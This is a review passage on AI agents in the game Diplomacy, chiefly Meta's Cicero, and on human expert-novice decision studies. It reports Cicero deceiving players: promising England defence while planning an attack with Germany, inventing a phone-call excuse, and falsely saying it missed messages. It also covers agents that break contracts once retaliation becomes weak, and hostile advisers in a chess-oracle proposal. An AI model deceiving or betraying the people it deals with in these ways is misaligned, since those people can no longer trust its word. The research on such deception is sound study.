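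2. It improves these predictions through planning, then chooses its own orders and the orders it wants from the player it is talking to.
3. The language model drafts several messages that fit those orders.
4. Filters remove drafts that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would harm Cicero's position.

Training a language model only to imitate human messages would not steer it towards requesting the moves that Cicero needed. The researchers therefore trained it to write messages from a plan. This required labelling each message in the records with the orders that the sender and recipient had in mind. The orders that players went on to give were unreliable labels, because people lie and change their minds, so the researchers trained another model on conversations that seemed truthful and used it to predict what the two players would do if they stopped talking after that message. In a small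 test, these labels matched the content of the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

During a game, the planning program supplies the orders. If the plan is for Italy to enter Bulgaria with Austria's help, the language model might ask Austria to support the move. Diplomacy experts rated unfiltered drafts for 126 situations. They judged 93% consistent with the plan and 37% notably good compared with an average person's message. For a language model that saw neither the plan nor the board, the figures were 76% and 21%.

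When Cicero wrote about its own moves, it based the message on the orders it currently intended to give. This made it largely honest at the time of writing, but it revised its plan after every message it sent or received, so it could still break an agreement. When it proposed moves to the other player, it chose the ones that would help Cicero most from among the orders that player seemed likely to give.

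The filters included 16 classifiers trained to tell human messages from faulty ones. On a set of 362 examples, they caught 83% of the nonsense messages. A second filter blocked messages that did not fit the plan. In a test, it blocked 24% of all messages, including about two-thirds of those it should have blocked. A third estimated how the other players would react and removed messages that would leave Cicero worse off, such as one warning a player of a coming attack. Some mistakes still got through. In an example published by Meta AI, Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice and then contradicted the request.

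### Planning that stays close to human play

Imitation is also a poor way to choose moves. Suppose a player thanks an imitating program for agreeing to leave Paris, when it never agreed to. In the game records it learned from, such messages usually follow a real agreement, so the program may leave Paris even if this is a serious mistake.

Cicero therefore combines what people usually do with what would benefit them. Let τ(a) be the probability that the human model gives to action a after seeing the board and the conversation. Let Q(a) be the action's expected value to the player. The predicted probability P(a) is proportional to

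τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

The larger the constant λ, the more closely the prediction follows the human model. When λ is small, the prediction depends mostly on what the player stands to gain.

In this invented example, England has promised Cicero, playing France, to withdraw a fleet. The values are England's expected shares of the final score.

| | Withdraw | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the human model | 80% | 20% |
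| Value to England | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Prediction with λ = 0.1 | 60% | 40% |
| Prediction with λ = 0.02 | 3% | 97% |

For λ = 0.1, the weight for withdrawing is 0.8 × e² ≈ 5.9, and the weight for attacking is 0.2 × e³ ≈ 4.0. Dividing each weight by their total gives probabilities of about 60% and 40%. With the smaller constant, England's gain from attacking outweighs the promise almost completely. Cicero can therefore doubt a promise without first classifying the message as a lie.

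The value of each action to England also depends on what Cicero does, so the program repeats the calculation for both players, each time using the average of its earlier predictions about the other player. It does this separately for each opponent, because talks are private and a player about to be attacked doesn't know what the attackers have agreed.

Once it has predicted the other players, Cicero chooses the action with the highest value of

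Q(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ = 0.003.

This constant is smaller than the one Cicero uses to predict other players. On the example's scale, an action that people would choose once in a thousand times loses only 0.02 in this comparison. Cicero therefore predicts that others will play much as people do, but its own play can depart more from human habits.

The values come from a network that the researchers trained through self-play, with a penalty for departing from human play. The human models in Hanabi were trained with a similar penalty.

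Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues show how England's reply changes Cicero's moves after Cicero, playing France, has offered to stop fighting. When England agrees to leave the English Channel if Cicero also withdraws, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will leave, and it pulls back its fleet and moves its armies away from the coast. When England sends a hostile reply, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability and stays to defend. In a third version, England asks Cicero to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland as well. Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

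Cicero calculated only how its messages would affect the current turn, not how breaking a promise might lose it an ally several turns later.

### The 2022 league test

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy, against six people in each game. It faced 82 different opponents and sent 5,277 messages, or about 132 per game. Counting replies, it exchanged an average of 292 messages per game.

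Cicero's average score was 25.8%, and its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game league tournament, which had 21 participants and counted each player's best three games.

Cicero's score was more than double the human average, but this comparison exaggerates its lead. The seven players' shares add up to 100%, so when one player takes 25.8%, the other six average 12.4%. Cicero's score was 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%. That is a strong result against players of mixed ability, but at least one person in the league did better, so the best players were either close to Cicero or ahead of it.

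The players could not see one another's usernames. The website told users that it had taken part in AI research and that some game modes included AI agents, but not that they were playing with one in these games. The researchers revealed Cicero's identity after the experiment. No in-game message suggested that a player had noticed, although one person said after a game that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot. The results therefore show how people treated a player they took to be human. People who know they are negotiating with a program might trust it less or try to exploit it.

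### What the winning score leaves open

A player can win at Diplomacy by planning better moves, negotiating better, or both. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) points out that the league test did not show which explains Cicero's success. Diplodocus, which used a closely related planning method, averaged a score of 26% to 27% in games with people where nobody could send messages. This suggests that planning could account for much of Cicero's score. Conversation may still have helped, because a player who stays silent while others talk might end up without allies.

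Records of human games suggest that conversation matters. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label eight negotiation tactics in webDiplomacy messages. Use of each tactic correlated with gaining more centres that year, most strongly for discussing specific moves (r = 0.24). Eventual winners also used the tactics more often than losers with the same number of centres. But these records have a similar problem, because skilled players may simply plan well and also talk a lot. A cleaner test would give several agents the same planning program, vary only how well they negotiate, and enter them all in the same league.

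The league's format probably helped Cicero too. Players had five minutes each turn to plan their moves and negotiate, which left less than a minute for each possible ally. A program can hold six conversations without getting tired or losing track of any. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues suspect that time pressure also made people less likely to notice Cicero's mistakes, and they expect longer negotiations to be harder for it. Some of Cicero's lead may therefore come from speed, as in Overcooked.

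Usernames were hidden, so unlike the people in the Overcooked experiments, league players could not recognise the agent from one game to the next. Cicero therefore could not gain a reputation for keeping or breaking its word, and the test provides little evidence about a partner that people deal with for years.

### Language models in the full game

Cicero needed thousands of human games and a planning program built for Diplomacy. General-purpose language models had trouble with the game at first. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested models on a minimal single-player version, and only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o could finish it. *DipLLM* (2025) trained a small language model to choose moves, but only for the game without talking.

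*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) made the full game playable for models with no special training. Its system describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and gives each model a private diary. The model under test always played France, and six copies of a smaller model, Devstral-Small, played the other powers. Each tested model played 20 games, with three rounds of messages per turn. Games ended by the in-game year 1925. A player who lasted until then scored 25 points plus one for each centre, and an early win earned a bonus.

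OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 41.2, and Gemma 3 12B scored lowest, with 29.4. The leading models were too close to rank reliably. Scores rose with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers (r = 0.65), so the test seems to measure a general difference in ability. The instructions also mattered a great deal. Playing as France, Devstral-Small won three of ten games with the basic instructions and nine of ten with instructions that urged it to attack. A low score may therefore mean that a model was too passive, even if it could have planned a good attack.

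One result suggests that good relations can hold a strong player back. o3 beat Kimi-K2, another leading model, by 3.1 points without conversation but by only 0.65 points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other powers rated their relationship with o3 much more favourably, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 became reluctant to take territory from its allies. This explanation is tentative, because 20 games per model are too few to be confident that conversation reduced the lead.

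No people took part in these games or in *AI Diplomacy* (2025), a series of public matches in which the media company Every drew seven players at a time from 18 language models. Li and colleagues came closer to a human comparison by giving language models situations from recorded human games and asking them to write the next messages. The models used a different mix of tactics from people, and further training on human messages made them more similar. But nobody replied to the models' messages, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would have cooperated.

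In *Cognitive team models in press Diplomacy*, Lapso, Peterson and Miller (2026) built agents that model each other player and use the model to predict intentions when joining or leaving a coalition. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill (2026) used a different game of conquest with private talks and collected more than 1,100 games and 16,000 conversations. Cicero played 40 games, and the much larger sample makes it easier to separate skill from luck. Duffy and colleagues list human opponents as future work, and most of the evidence about how people fare against a program in full Diplomacy still comes from games with Cicero.

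## Trust, lying and advice in later Diplomacy studies

The people who played against Cicero in the 2022 league were not told they were playing with a program. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports a re-test in which the players knew that bots were present. Each of the 24 games had two to four people, and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. In total, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. The players came from Diplomacy forums and earned at least $70 for a game of about three hours. They had ten minutes per turn, twice as long as in the league.

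Before each round of talks, the players entered the orders they intended to give. They then negotiated and could change those orders. They marked every message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and every message they received as true or a lie. They also guessed which powers were bots. For Cicero, the researchers logged the orders it was planning when it wrote its messages.

### How the researchers measured broken promises and persuasion

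Comparing what players say with what they do requires a program that can turn ordinary English into moves. The researchers labelled 8,878 remarks from earlier games and trained such a program on them. They then defined two measures. Let m be a move that player i mentions to player j.

- **Broken commitment:** i agrees to make move m, but m is not among i's final orders.
- **Persuasion:** i suggests move m to j, m is not among the orders j entered before the talks, and m is among j's final orders.

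Suppose Germany plans to enter the North Sea, and England suggests Sweden instead. If Germany goes to Sweden, England has persuaded it. If Germany agrees to go to Sweden but attacks Norway, Germany has broken a commitment.

A player who breaks a commitment has not necessarily lied, because they may have promised sincerely and then had to deal with a new threat. Some lies also don't refer to a particular move. In one game, a person playing Italy falsely told Turkey that they could work together against Austria, so the program had no move to check.

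### A strong player that people distrusted

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Its advantage depended on the power it played. People playing Austria finished with an average of 1.0 supply centres, compared with 7.9 for Cicero. For Italy, the averages were 3.9 and 4.1.

The table divides the messages by sender and recipient. The percentages for lies and broken commitments are shares of the messages in each row, and the last column gives the share of persuasion attempts that succeeded.

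| Sender and recipient | Messages | Sender marked as a lie | Recipient took for a lie | Counted as a broken commitment | Persuasion succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 2.0% | 7.1% | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 5.3% | not recorded | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | not recorded | 14.4% | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | not recorded | not recorded | 0.6% | 7.0% |

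People suspected Cicero's messages of being lies twice as often as they suspected other people's, but they were poor judges of lies. In messages between people, senders marked 45 as lies, and recipients caught only five of them. Recipients also suspected 157 messages that the senders had not marked as lies. A program might do better. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) flags proposals that are likely to be deceptive, using a part of Cicero that estimates the value of moves.

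People were much better at recognising the bots. The researchers scored the players' guesses with a measure that reaches 1 when a player finds every bot and mistakes no person for a bot. The average score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end of the game.

People also lied to Cicero between two and three times as often as to each other. Lies made up 5.3% of the messages they sent to Cicero and 2.0% of those they sent to other people. The published rates, 3.7% and 0.6%, differ sixfold because both are shares of all 7,395 messages that people sent, and more than twice as many of those went to Cicero as to other people. The researchers suggest that people did not expect Cicero to hold a grudge. According to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), people lied to Cicero more once they had recognised it as an AI.

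### How far the measures can be trusted

Cicero broke commitments in a smaller share of its messages than people did, but the program used to detect broken commitments was unreliable. Experts checked 4,792 messages and confirmed 20 of the 39 cases the program had flagged, a precision of 0.51. They also found eight cases it had missed. If these errors were spread evenly, the corrected rates would be about 0.5% for Cicero's messages to people, 0.9% for people's messages to Cicero and 1.1% for messages between people. But the errors may be uneven, because the program sometimes counted a short answer such as "Sure" as a promise to make a move that nobody had discussed. If people gave such answers more often than Cicero did, their measured rate would be too high.

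Cicero also sent far more messages than people did, about 205 per game for each copy compared with 107 for each person. The program flagged a similar number of broken commitments per player in each game, 1.3 for Cicero and 1.4 for people, so a single message from Cicero was less likely to contain a broken commitment.

Later language models may be much less reliable than Cicero, although the figures are preliminary. Duffy and colleagues used two copies of GPT-4o to judge whether models kept their promises in eight Diplomacy games per model. The models broke between 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi-K2) of their promises. These rates can't be compared directly with Cicero's because they are shares of promises, not messages, and most Diplomacy messages contain no promise.

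The measure of persuasion was more accurate, with a precision of 0.81. People and Cicero both tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages, but people succeeded with other people almost twice as often as Cicero did. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told USC Viterbi that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

Poor arguments may not be the only reason Cicero struggled to persuade players. The players usually knew when they were talking to a bot, and may have rejected proposals from Cicero that they would have accepted from a person. Cicero also tended to propose moves that the other player already seemed likely to make, and agreeing to an already planned move did not count as persuasion. An experiment could separate these causes by giving people the same proposals under a human name and under a bot's name. Cicero also dates from 2022, and by 2026 newer AI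 systems had been more persuasive than human experts in other settings.

In a survey after the games, 52% of responses disagreed that the player could make plans with the AIs, compared with 31% for other players. Cicero was the strongest player at the table and kept its promises about as well as people did, yet people believed it less and lied to it more. Designers of a partner for a weaker party can't assume that skill and a good record will earn trust. The weaker party may also be the one that cheats, especially if it thinks cheating a machine has no consequences.

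### Games between copies of Cicero

The researchers also tested how much conversation contributed to Cicero's score. They ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero held all seven seats, with three copies that could send messages and four that could not. In a third of the games, the three could write freely. In another third, they could send only messages about moves. In the rest, the researchers replaced their messages with random ones from old games, matched by sender, recipient and year.

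Sensible messages helped very little. The copies that sent only messages about moves did best, but they gained 0.2 more supply centres than those that sent random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 centres.

This supports the view that Cicero won mainly through planning. It is weaker evidence about games with people, because copies of Cicero rarely persuaded one another and may have been able to predict each other's moves without talking. A person who receives nonsense from an ally would probably look for another.

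### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's messages to make it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) reject this description in *AI Deception*. They define deception as systematically creating false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth, so a program can deceive whether or not it has beliefs or intentions of its own.

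Park and colleagues searched the records of Cicero's games for examples of deception. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that the two of them were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero had not just changed its mind, because it had planned the attack before it made the promise. In another example, unrelated to any move, Cicero told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend, when a technical fault had taken it offline for ten minutes.

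Park told Courthouse News that his team had found "many examples of Cicero systematically deceiving the human players". These show that Cicero misled people, but not how often, because the team looked for examples of deception and did not calculate a rate.

Cicero's design helps explain how both descriptions could be partly right. Its messages followed its own planned orders only for the current turn. For later turns, a model that imitated people supplied the moves, so a promise about next year could reflect what people usually say in that position. Nothing in the design required remarks about a phone call to be true. Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that some messages contradicted Cicero's plans.

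Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, reports in an account published by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *AI Finds A Way* that Cicero went silent towards a player when it planned a move that player would dislike. Its language model drafted messages that were honest about the plan, and a filter that blocked messages that would hurt Cicero's position rejected every draft.

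On the next turn, Cicero often apologised and claimed that it had not seen the player's message in time. Zijlstra presumes that it learned this from the game records, where people often write such things after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well the first time. Players often accepted the move as a mistake and kept working with Cicero, which was by then in a better position.

The measure of broken commitments can't detect this tactic, because Cicero made no promise about a move. The low rates in the 2024 re-test are therefore compatible with the examples that Park and colleagues found. Cicero was fairly honest about its upcoming orders when it mentioned them, but it was less honest in a broader sense because the filter blocked true statements that would have hurt its position. A weaker party that checked only whether its partner's statements matched the partner's actions would miss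 much of what misled Cicero's opponents.

A program can also mislead people without using language. Zijlstra also played Austria against Diplodocus, the earlier agent built for the version of the game without talking. Playing Italy, Diplodocus entered one of his home centres, which players usually treat as an act of war. It then repeatedly gave his units support they didn't need, which he read as an offer to cooperate. When he began to work with it and left himself slightly exposed, it launched a crippling attack.

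### Agents that break agreements and agents that punish them

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, used simulated Diplomacy to test two natural responses to a partner that breaks its word: refusing to deal with it and retaliating. Their agents negotiated through formal contracts rather than natural language. Depending on the version, a contract either promised peace for the next turn or specified every move both sides would make. The agents simulated the outcomes of possible contracts and looked for deals that balanced the two sides' gains.

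When contracts were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not. The researchers then let some agents break contracts. The more sophisticated of these agents assumed that its partner would keep the contract and chose its own best move accordingly. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts. All the agents used the same trained networks to suggest and evaluate moves, so this advantage came only from breaking contracts.

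One defence was to ignore a deviator for the rest of the game. This reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. The other defence, sanctioning, worked better. After agent j broke a contract, a sanctioning agent i chose the move that maximised

Vᵢ − αVⱼ, with α = 1,

where V is an agent's estimated chance of winning. Suppose one move gives i a 20% chance and j a 30% chance, while another gives i 17% and j 10%. An agent that cares only about its own chances picks the first. The sanctioning agent picks the second, giving up three points to cost the deviator 20. (The numbers are invented.) When most players were sanctioning agents, deviators won less often than they did.

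Kramár and colleagues then built a deviator that could choose when to start cheating. It kept every contract until the immediate gain from cheating was high enough and the other players' ability to retaliate was low enough. The researchers tuned both thresholds to find the most successful deviator against six sanctioning agents. In games with peace contracts, this agent kept 99.8% of its agreements and won only 1.7% more often than the others. When it did cheat, it first did so on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. It won just over half of those games.

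Kramár and colleagues caution that punishment may not last, because it sets back the agents who punish, and they could learn to stop. Their result also depends on a rough balance of power. Six agents of similar ability could hurt the deviator for most of the game, and it cheated when they no longer could. Weaker agents might be unable to hurt a much stronger one even at the start, and so could have little power to keep it honest. The study did not test this case, but an experiment could, by giving the deviator a better planning program than the others.

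### Cicero as an adviser to novices

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) made Cicero an adviser to human players, rather than their rival as in the re-test. Its program, Pholus, shows a player the orders and messages that Cicero would choose in the same seat, and updates this advice each time the player sends a message. The player decides whether to use it.

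The study included 12 games and 41 players. The novices came mainly from university board-game clubs and had never played Diplomacy or learned its rules. The veterans came from Diplomacy websites and tournaments. On every turn, the program randomly assigned each player to receive no advice, advice on messages, advice on moves, or both kinds of advice.

Novices accepted 32.6% of the advice on moves and 6.3% of the suggested messages, while veterans accepted 6.4% and 3.4% respectively. The figures for messages probably understate their influence, because players often rewrote a suggestion in their own words. One player turned "bounce in Galicia again?" into a full sentence with the same meaning.

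Gu and colleagues estimated the effect of advice by comparing how many supply centres players gained per turn under each setting, allowing for the player's power, their experience and the stage of the game. Players did best with advice on both moves and messages. Advice on moves alone had a slight positive effect, and no advice had a slight negative one, about 0.05 centres per turn. Advice on messages alone was also associated with worse results.

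The researchers conclude that advice brought novices up to the level of veterans. They cite five games in which novices received both kinds of advice. Only one player was eliminated early in those games, compared with the usual three or four. In the other four games, the novices finished with more centres than they started with.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The estimated effects are small and come from only 12 games. Changing the setting every turn lets researchers compare the same player with and without advice, but the benefit of a good move may come two turns later, when the player has a different setting. No group of novices played whole games without advice, so the study can't show how novices would have finished on their own. Cicero won eight of the 12 games, so even advised players usually lost to it.

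At the start of a turn, an average of 80% of novices' orders matched Pholus's advice. This agreement fell by about 10% by the end of the turn, presumably because negotiation had given them reasons to change their plans. The agreement does not show how much novices learned from Pholus, since they may have thought of many of the same moves themselves.

People sometimes had good reasons to reject the advice. In one game, a person playing Italy had just taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it. Pholus suggested replies that would deflect Russia's complaint about the attack. The player ignored them and asked Turkey to support the army in Warsaw. Turkey agreed, and Italy kept the city.

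Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the program could recommend attacking a power that the player wanted as an ally. They suspect that the advice suited Cicero's aims better than the player's. Chess engines cause a similar problem when they choose a move that their partner can't follow up. In Diplomacy, the player may be able to carry out the advice but want something different from the game.

Of the games in these studies, Diplomacy has the clearest conflict of goals. Players can influence each other through free conversation, although in the re-test the stronger player was the less persuasive one. They also depend on each other, but this dependence shifts as they gain and lose ground. Cicero is much more skilled than most people, but its advantage over the best players is uncertain. Players can check every order once it is revealed, but not the plans or private talks behind it. These are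 the only private knowledge, and every player has some. Cicero has a partial advantage in prediction because it learned from tens of thousands of human games, but people learned to recognise its habits within a few hours. The gap in ability has almost no breadth because it lies within a single kind of game, though the re-test placed several copies of the stronger player in the same game.

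## Studies of human experts working with novices

Every pair described so far has included at least one program, but psychologists have also studied pairs of people in which one knows or sees more than the other. The gap between two people is small compared with the gap between a chess engine and a club player, but people can ask questions, explain themselves and say how sure they are. Most of the game-playing agents could do none of this. Cicero could talk, but it did not explain its advice to novices.

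### Experts and novices describing New York

Isaacs and Clark (1987), in *References in Conversations Between Experts and Novices*, asked pairs of people to arrange postcards of New York landmarks. One partner described the cards in order, and the other had to find each card and put it in its place. Some participants knew the city and others didn't, so a pair could be two experts, two novices or one of each. The partners worked out each other's level of knowledge within a few exchanges and changed how they spoke to suit it.

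A name is the shortest way to pick out a landmark, but it works only if the listener knows it. Suppose the speaker says "the Flatiron Building". A listener who knows New York puts the card in place and waits for the next one. A listener who doesn't might ask whether that is the building shaped like a wedge. The speaker learns from the question that names alone aren't enough, and can add a description to each name from then on. Similarly, a novice speaker who describes a thin triangular building and hears "the Flatiron" in reply can infer that the listener knows the city.

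In the mixed pairs, experts supplied names and novices learned them, which made later references shorter. The gap in knowledge therefore narrowed during the task.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) explain such conversations by treating reference as a joint task. The speaker offers a noun phrase, and the partners repair, expand or replace it until both accept it. They try to keep their combined effort low, so speakers prefer to start with a simple phrase that the listener can accept just by letting the conversation continue. On this account, an expert risks very little by trying a bare name. If the novice doesn't recognize it, the pair needs one extra question, and the expert learns something about the novice.

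In a later experiment, reported in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), one pair needed 54 words and six turns to settle on a figure the first time, but only 11 words by the third round and four by the sixth. Isaacs and Clark also found that pairs became more efficient. However, people with equal knowledge also shorten their references with practice, so a falling word count doesn't prove that an expert has adapted to a novice. Showing that requires a comparison with pairs of two experts and pairs of two novices, which the postcard study included.

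The Hanabi agents that misread each other's colour hints could not ask what a hint meant, whereas in the postcard task one question was enough to repair a misunderstanding. The novice could also check the expert's description against the cards, and both partners wanted the same arrangement. An expert's advice is harder to use when the novice has no such way to check it.

### Sharing confidence in a joint judgement

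When two people disagree and neither can prove the other wrong, they have to decide how much each opinion should count. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) studied this with a task that measured each person's accuracy precisely. Two people saw two displays for 85 milliseconds each. Each display contained six striped patches, and one patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained the odd patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they had a joint answer.

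The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, s, or how steeply their answers improve as the odd patch becomes easier to see. They measured the sensitivity of the joint answers in the same way and compared it with four predictions. Each prediction assumes that the partners share a different kind of information and make the best possible use of it.

| What the partners share | Highest sensitivity the pair can reach |
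|---|---|
| Only their answers, with a coin flip to settle disagreements | (s₁ + s₂)/2 |
| Only their answers, but feedback teaches them who is better | the larger of s₁ and s₂ |
| How confident each of them is | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 |
| What each of them saw and how reliable it is | √(s₁² + s₂²) |

The third formula follows from a simple model of confidence. Each person sees evidence x, which is positive if it favours the first display and negative if it favours the second, and which has a random error of typical size σ. The person's confidence is x/σ. The pair adds the two confidences and picks the first display if the total is positive. If the true difference in contrast is d, the total averages d/σ₁ + d/σ₂. Each confidence has a random error of size 1, so the total has an error of size √2. Dividing the average by this error gives d(1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂)/√2. Sensitivity s is proportional to 1/σ, so the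 pair's sensitivity is (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

Adding confidences can mislead a pair. Suppose a sharp observer with an error of 1 sees evidence of 1 for the first display, while a poor observer with an error of 5 sees evidence of 6 for the second. Confidence is evidence divided by error (σ), so their confidences are 1 and 1.2, and the pair follows the poor observer. Someone who knew both errors would divide each confidence by σ again, get 1 and 0.24, and follow the sharp observer. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* attributes the loss to the listener hearing only the ratio, without being able to tell how much of it comes from what the partner saw and how much from the partner's reliability.

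A pair that shares confidence does better than its stronger member only if (s₁ + s₂)/√2 is larger than s₁, where s₁ is the stronger member's sensitivity. This requires

s₂/s₁ > √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41.

The table applies the formulas at one level of difficulty, where the stronger observer alone is right 84% of the time. The partner's sensitivity is 80%, 41% or 20% of the stronger observer's.

| Partner's relative sensitivity | Partner alone | Pair sharing confidence | Pair sharing evidence and reliability |
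|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79% | 90% | 90% |
| 41% | 66% | 84% | 86% |
| 20% | 58% | 80% | 85% |

The stronger observer gains about six percentage points with the first partner but loses four with the last, even though both observers report their confidence honestly. Even perfect sharing with the last partner would add only about half a point, so the pair would lose almost nothing by ignoring the weaker partner.

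### Evidence for the limit, and two challenges

In the first experiment, the weaker member of each pair had more than half the sensitivity of the stronger member. The 15 pairs did significantly better than their better members, as both sharing models predict. In a second experiment, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one person's display, to both or to neither. Pairs with equal noise still gained from talking, but pairs with unequal noise did not. In most cases where the weaker member's sensitivity was below 40% of the stronger member's, the pair did worse than the stronger member alone.

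Bahrami and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the gain at different levels of inequality. The line crosses the break-even point at a ratio of about 0.43, close to the predicted 0.41. But the 44 data points used for the fit come from only 11 pairs, so they are not independent.

Two further experiments examined what pairs needed to do better than their stronger members. In one, the members of 14 pairs learned each other's answers and received feedback but couldn't talk, and the pairs did no better than their stronger members. In the other, 11 pairs talked but never found out whether they were right, and they still did better than their stronger members.

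The added noise changed at random from trial to trial, so neither partner could learn to defer to the other. A lasting gap might be less harmful, because the weaker partner would have time to notice it.

Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, questioned whether the pairs needed to interact, and reproduced the benefit without letting anyone talk. According to Bownds (2012), the best results came from taking the more confident person's answer on each question. This is consistent with the finding that confidence is useful, but it suggests that a computer could collect the two confidence ratings and choose the answer. The rule depends on confidence being a good guide to accuracy. It would fail on a trick question that makes most people sure of the wrong answer, or with a novice too inexperienced to doubt a wrong answer.

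*Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence* supports the basic result in younger people. Its 18 pairs of younger adolescents reached 1.13 times the sensitivity of their stronger members, and its 16 pairs of older adolescents reached 1.25 times. The weaker members averaged 70% of the stronger members' sensitivity in the younger group and 76% in the older group. The confidence-sharing formula predicts 1.20 and 1.24 for such pairs, so the older group matched the prediction and the younger group fell somewhat short. The study does not show what happens when the gap in sensitivity is large.

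### Weighing both opinions too equally

*Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (Mahmoodi et al., 2015) found that telling partners which of them is better mostly doesn't help, though it should if the trouble is that they don't know how reliable each other's confidence is. In pairs in Denmark, Iran and China, participants gave the two opinions nearly equal weight even when the researchers told them how far apart their abilities were, and even when they could earn money by being accurate together.

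In these experiments, one person made the final decision for the pair. The researchers modelled it by multiplying each person's stated confidence, c, by the probability that this person is right, p, as judged from earlier trials. Confidence is positive for one answer and negative for the other, and the decision follows the sign of

p(self) × c(self) + γ × p(partner) × c(partner),

where γ sets how much the partner's opinion counts. Suppose the decider is right 80% of the time and reports a confidence of 3 for the first answer. The partner is right 55% of the time and reports a confidence of 4 for the second. With γ at 1, the total is 2.4 − 2.2 = 0.2, and the decider keeps the first answer. With γ at 1.5, the total is 2.4 − 3.3 = −0.9, and the decider switches to the weaker partner's answer. (The numbers are invented.)

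The better members of a pair tend to listen too much to their partners, and the worse members too little. This equality bias harms a pair's decisions most when the difference in ability is large. In Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), Bahrami, one of the researchers, gives the example of housemates choosing a utility supplier, who usually give everyone's view the same weight even if one of them understands money far better. The same article calls the bias an apparently universal human trait. Finding it in three countries with different cultures is good evidence that it is not a local habit, but not enough to show that it is universal.

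People may weight opinions equally for reasons other than misjudging ability. *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that equal weighting may avoid conflict or spread the responsibility for difficult decisions. The review also notes that members of small groups match each other's expressed confidence. This would hide a skill difference even from a partner trying to allow for it, since a hesitant novice and a confident expert would begin to sound alike.

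Later experiments tried to change the bias with hormones. *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* cites an earlier finding that testosterone made the better members rely more on their own judgement, as they should, but had the same effect on the worse members, so the pairs did worse overall. The researchers expected oxytocin to reduce the benefit of working together too, by making both members less self-centred, but they did not find this. An exploratory analysis instead suggested a benefit between 49 and 60 minutes after the dose, when both members were more inclined to follow the better one. This result comes from one time window chosen after the main prediction had failed, so it is weak evidence until it is replicated.

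The bias may also depend on having a partner who seems similarly skilled. Ordinary volunteers differ modestly in how well they spot a faint patch, and a person might defer immediately to someone who was obviously better. People can make the opposite error with programs, as when they distrusted Cicero in the Diplomacy re-test.

### A proposal for chess advisers that may lie

The partners in these experiments all wanted the right answer. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed a test in which the stronger party might work against the weaker one. A chess player would receive advice from a program far stronger than both players. The program would be either friendly, trying to help the player win, or hostile, trying to make the player lose. The player would know the odds of each but not which one was giving the advice.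 The paper calls these advisers oracles, meaning AI systems that can affect the world only by exchanging messages.

The training plan involves four programs: a player, an opponent, a friendly adviser and a hostile adviser. The opponent would train separately so that it didn't learn to exploit the presence of an adviser. In one version, the player commits to a move and can then keep it or switch to the adviser's recommendation, so the experimenters could see when advice changed a decision. They would look for how likely an adviser must be to be friendly before the player stops ignoring it. Miller and colleagues would consider a cut-off of 40% worse news than one of 20% for people who consult a powerful AI system. Once the advisers existed, people could take the player's place.

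Sometimes it makes sense to obey an adviser who is probably hostile. Suppose a prize is behind one of N doors and only the adviser knows which. Guessing wins with probability 1/N, and obeying wins whenever the adviser is friendly, so with ten doors a player should obey if the chance of friendliness is above 10%. The same reasoning applies to chess. Let w be the player's chance of winning alone, a the chance when following a friendly adviser, and f the probability that the adviser is friendly. If hostile advice always loses, obeying blindly is better than ignoring the adviser when

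f × a > w.

A player in a nearly lost position should try almost any advice, so accepting advice there is not evidence that the player can judge it. The proposal is to track the player's estimated chance of winning and exclude positions where it is close to zero.

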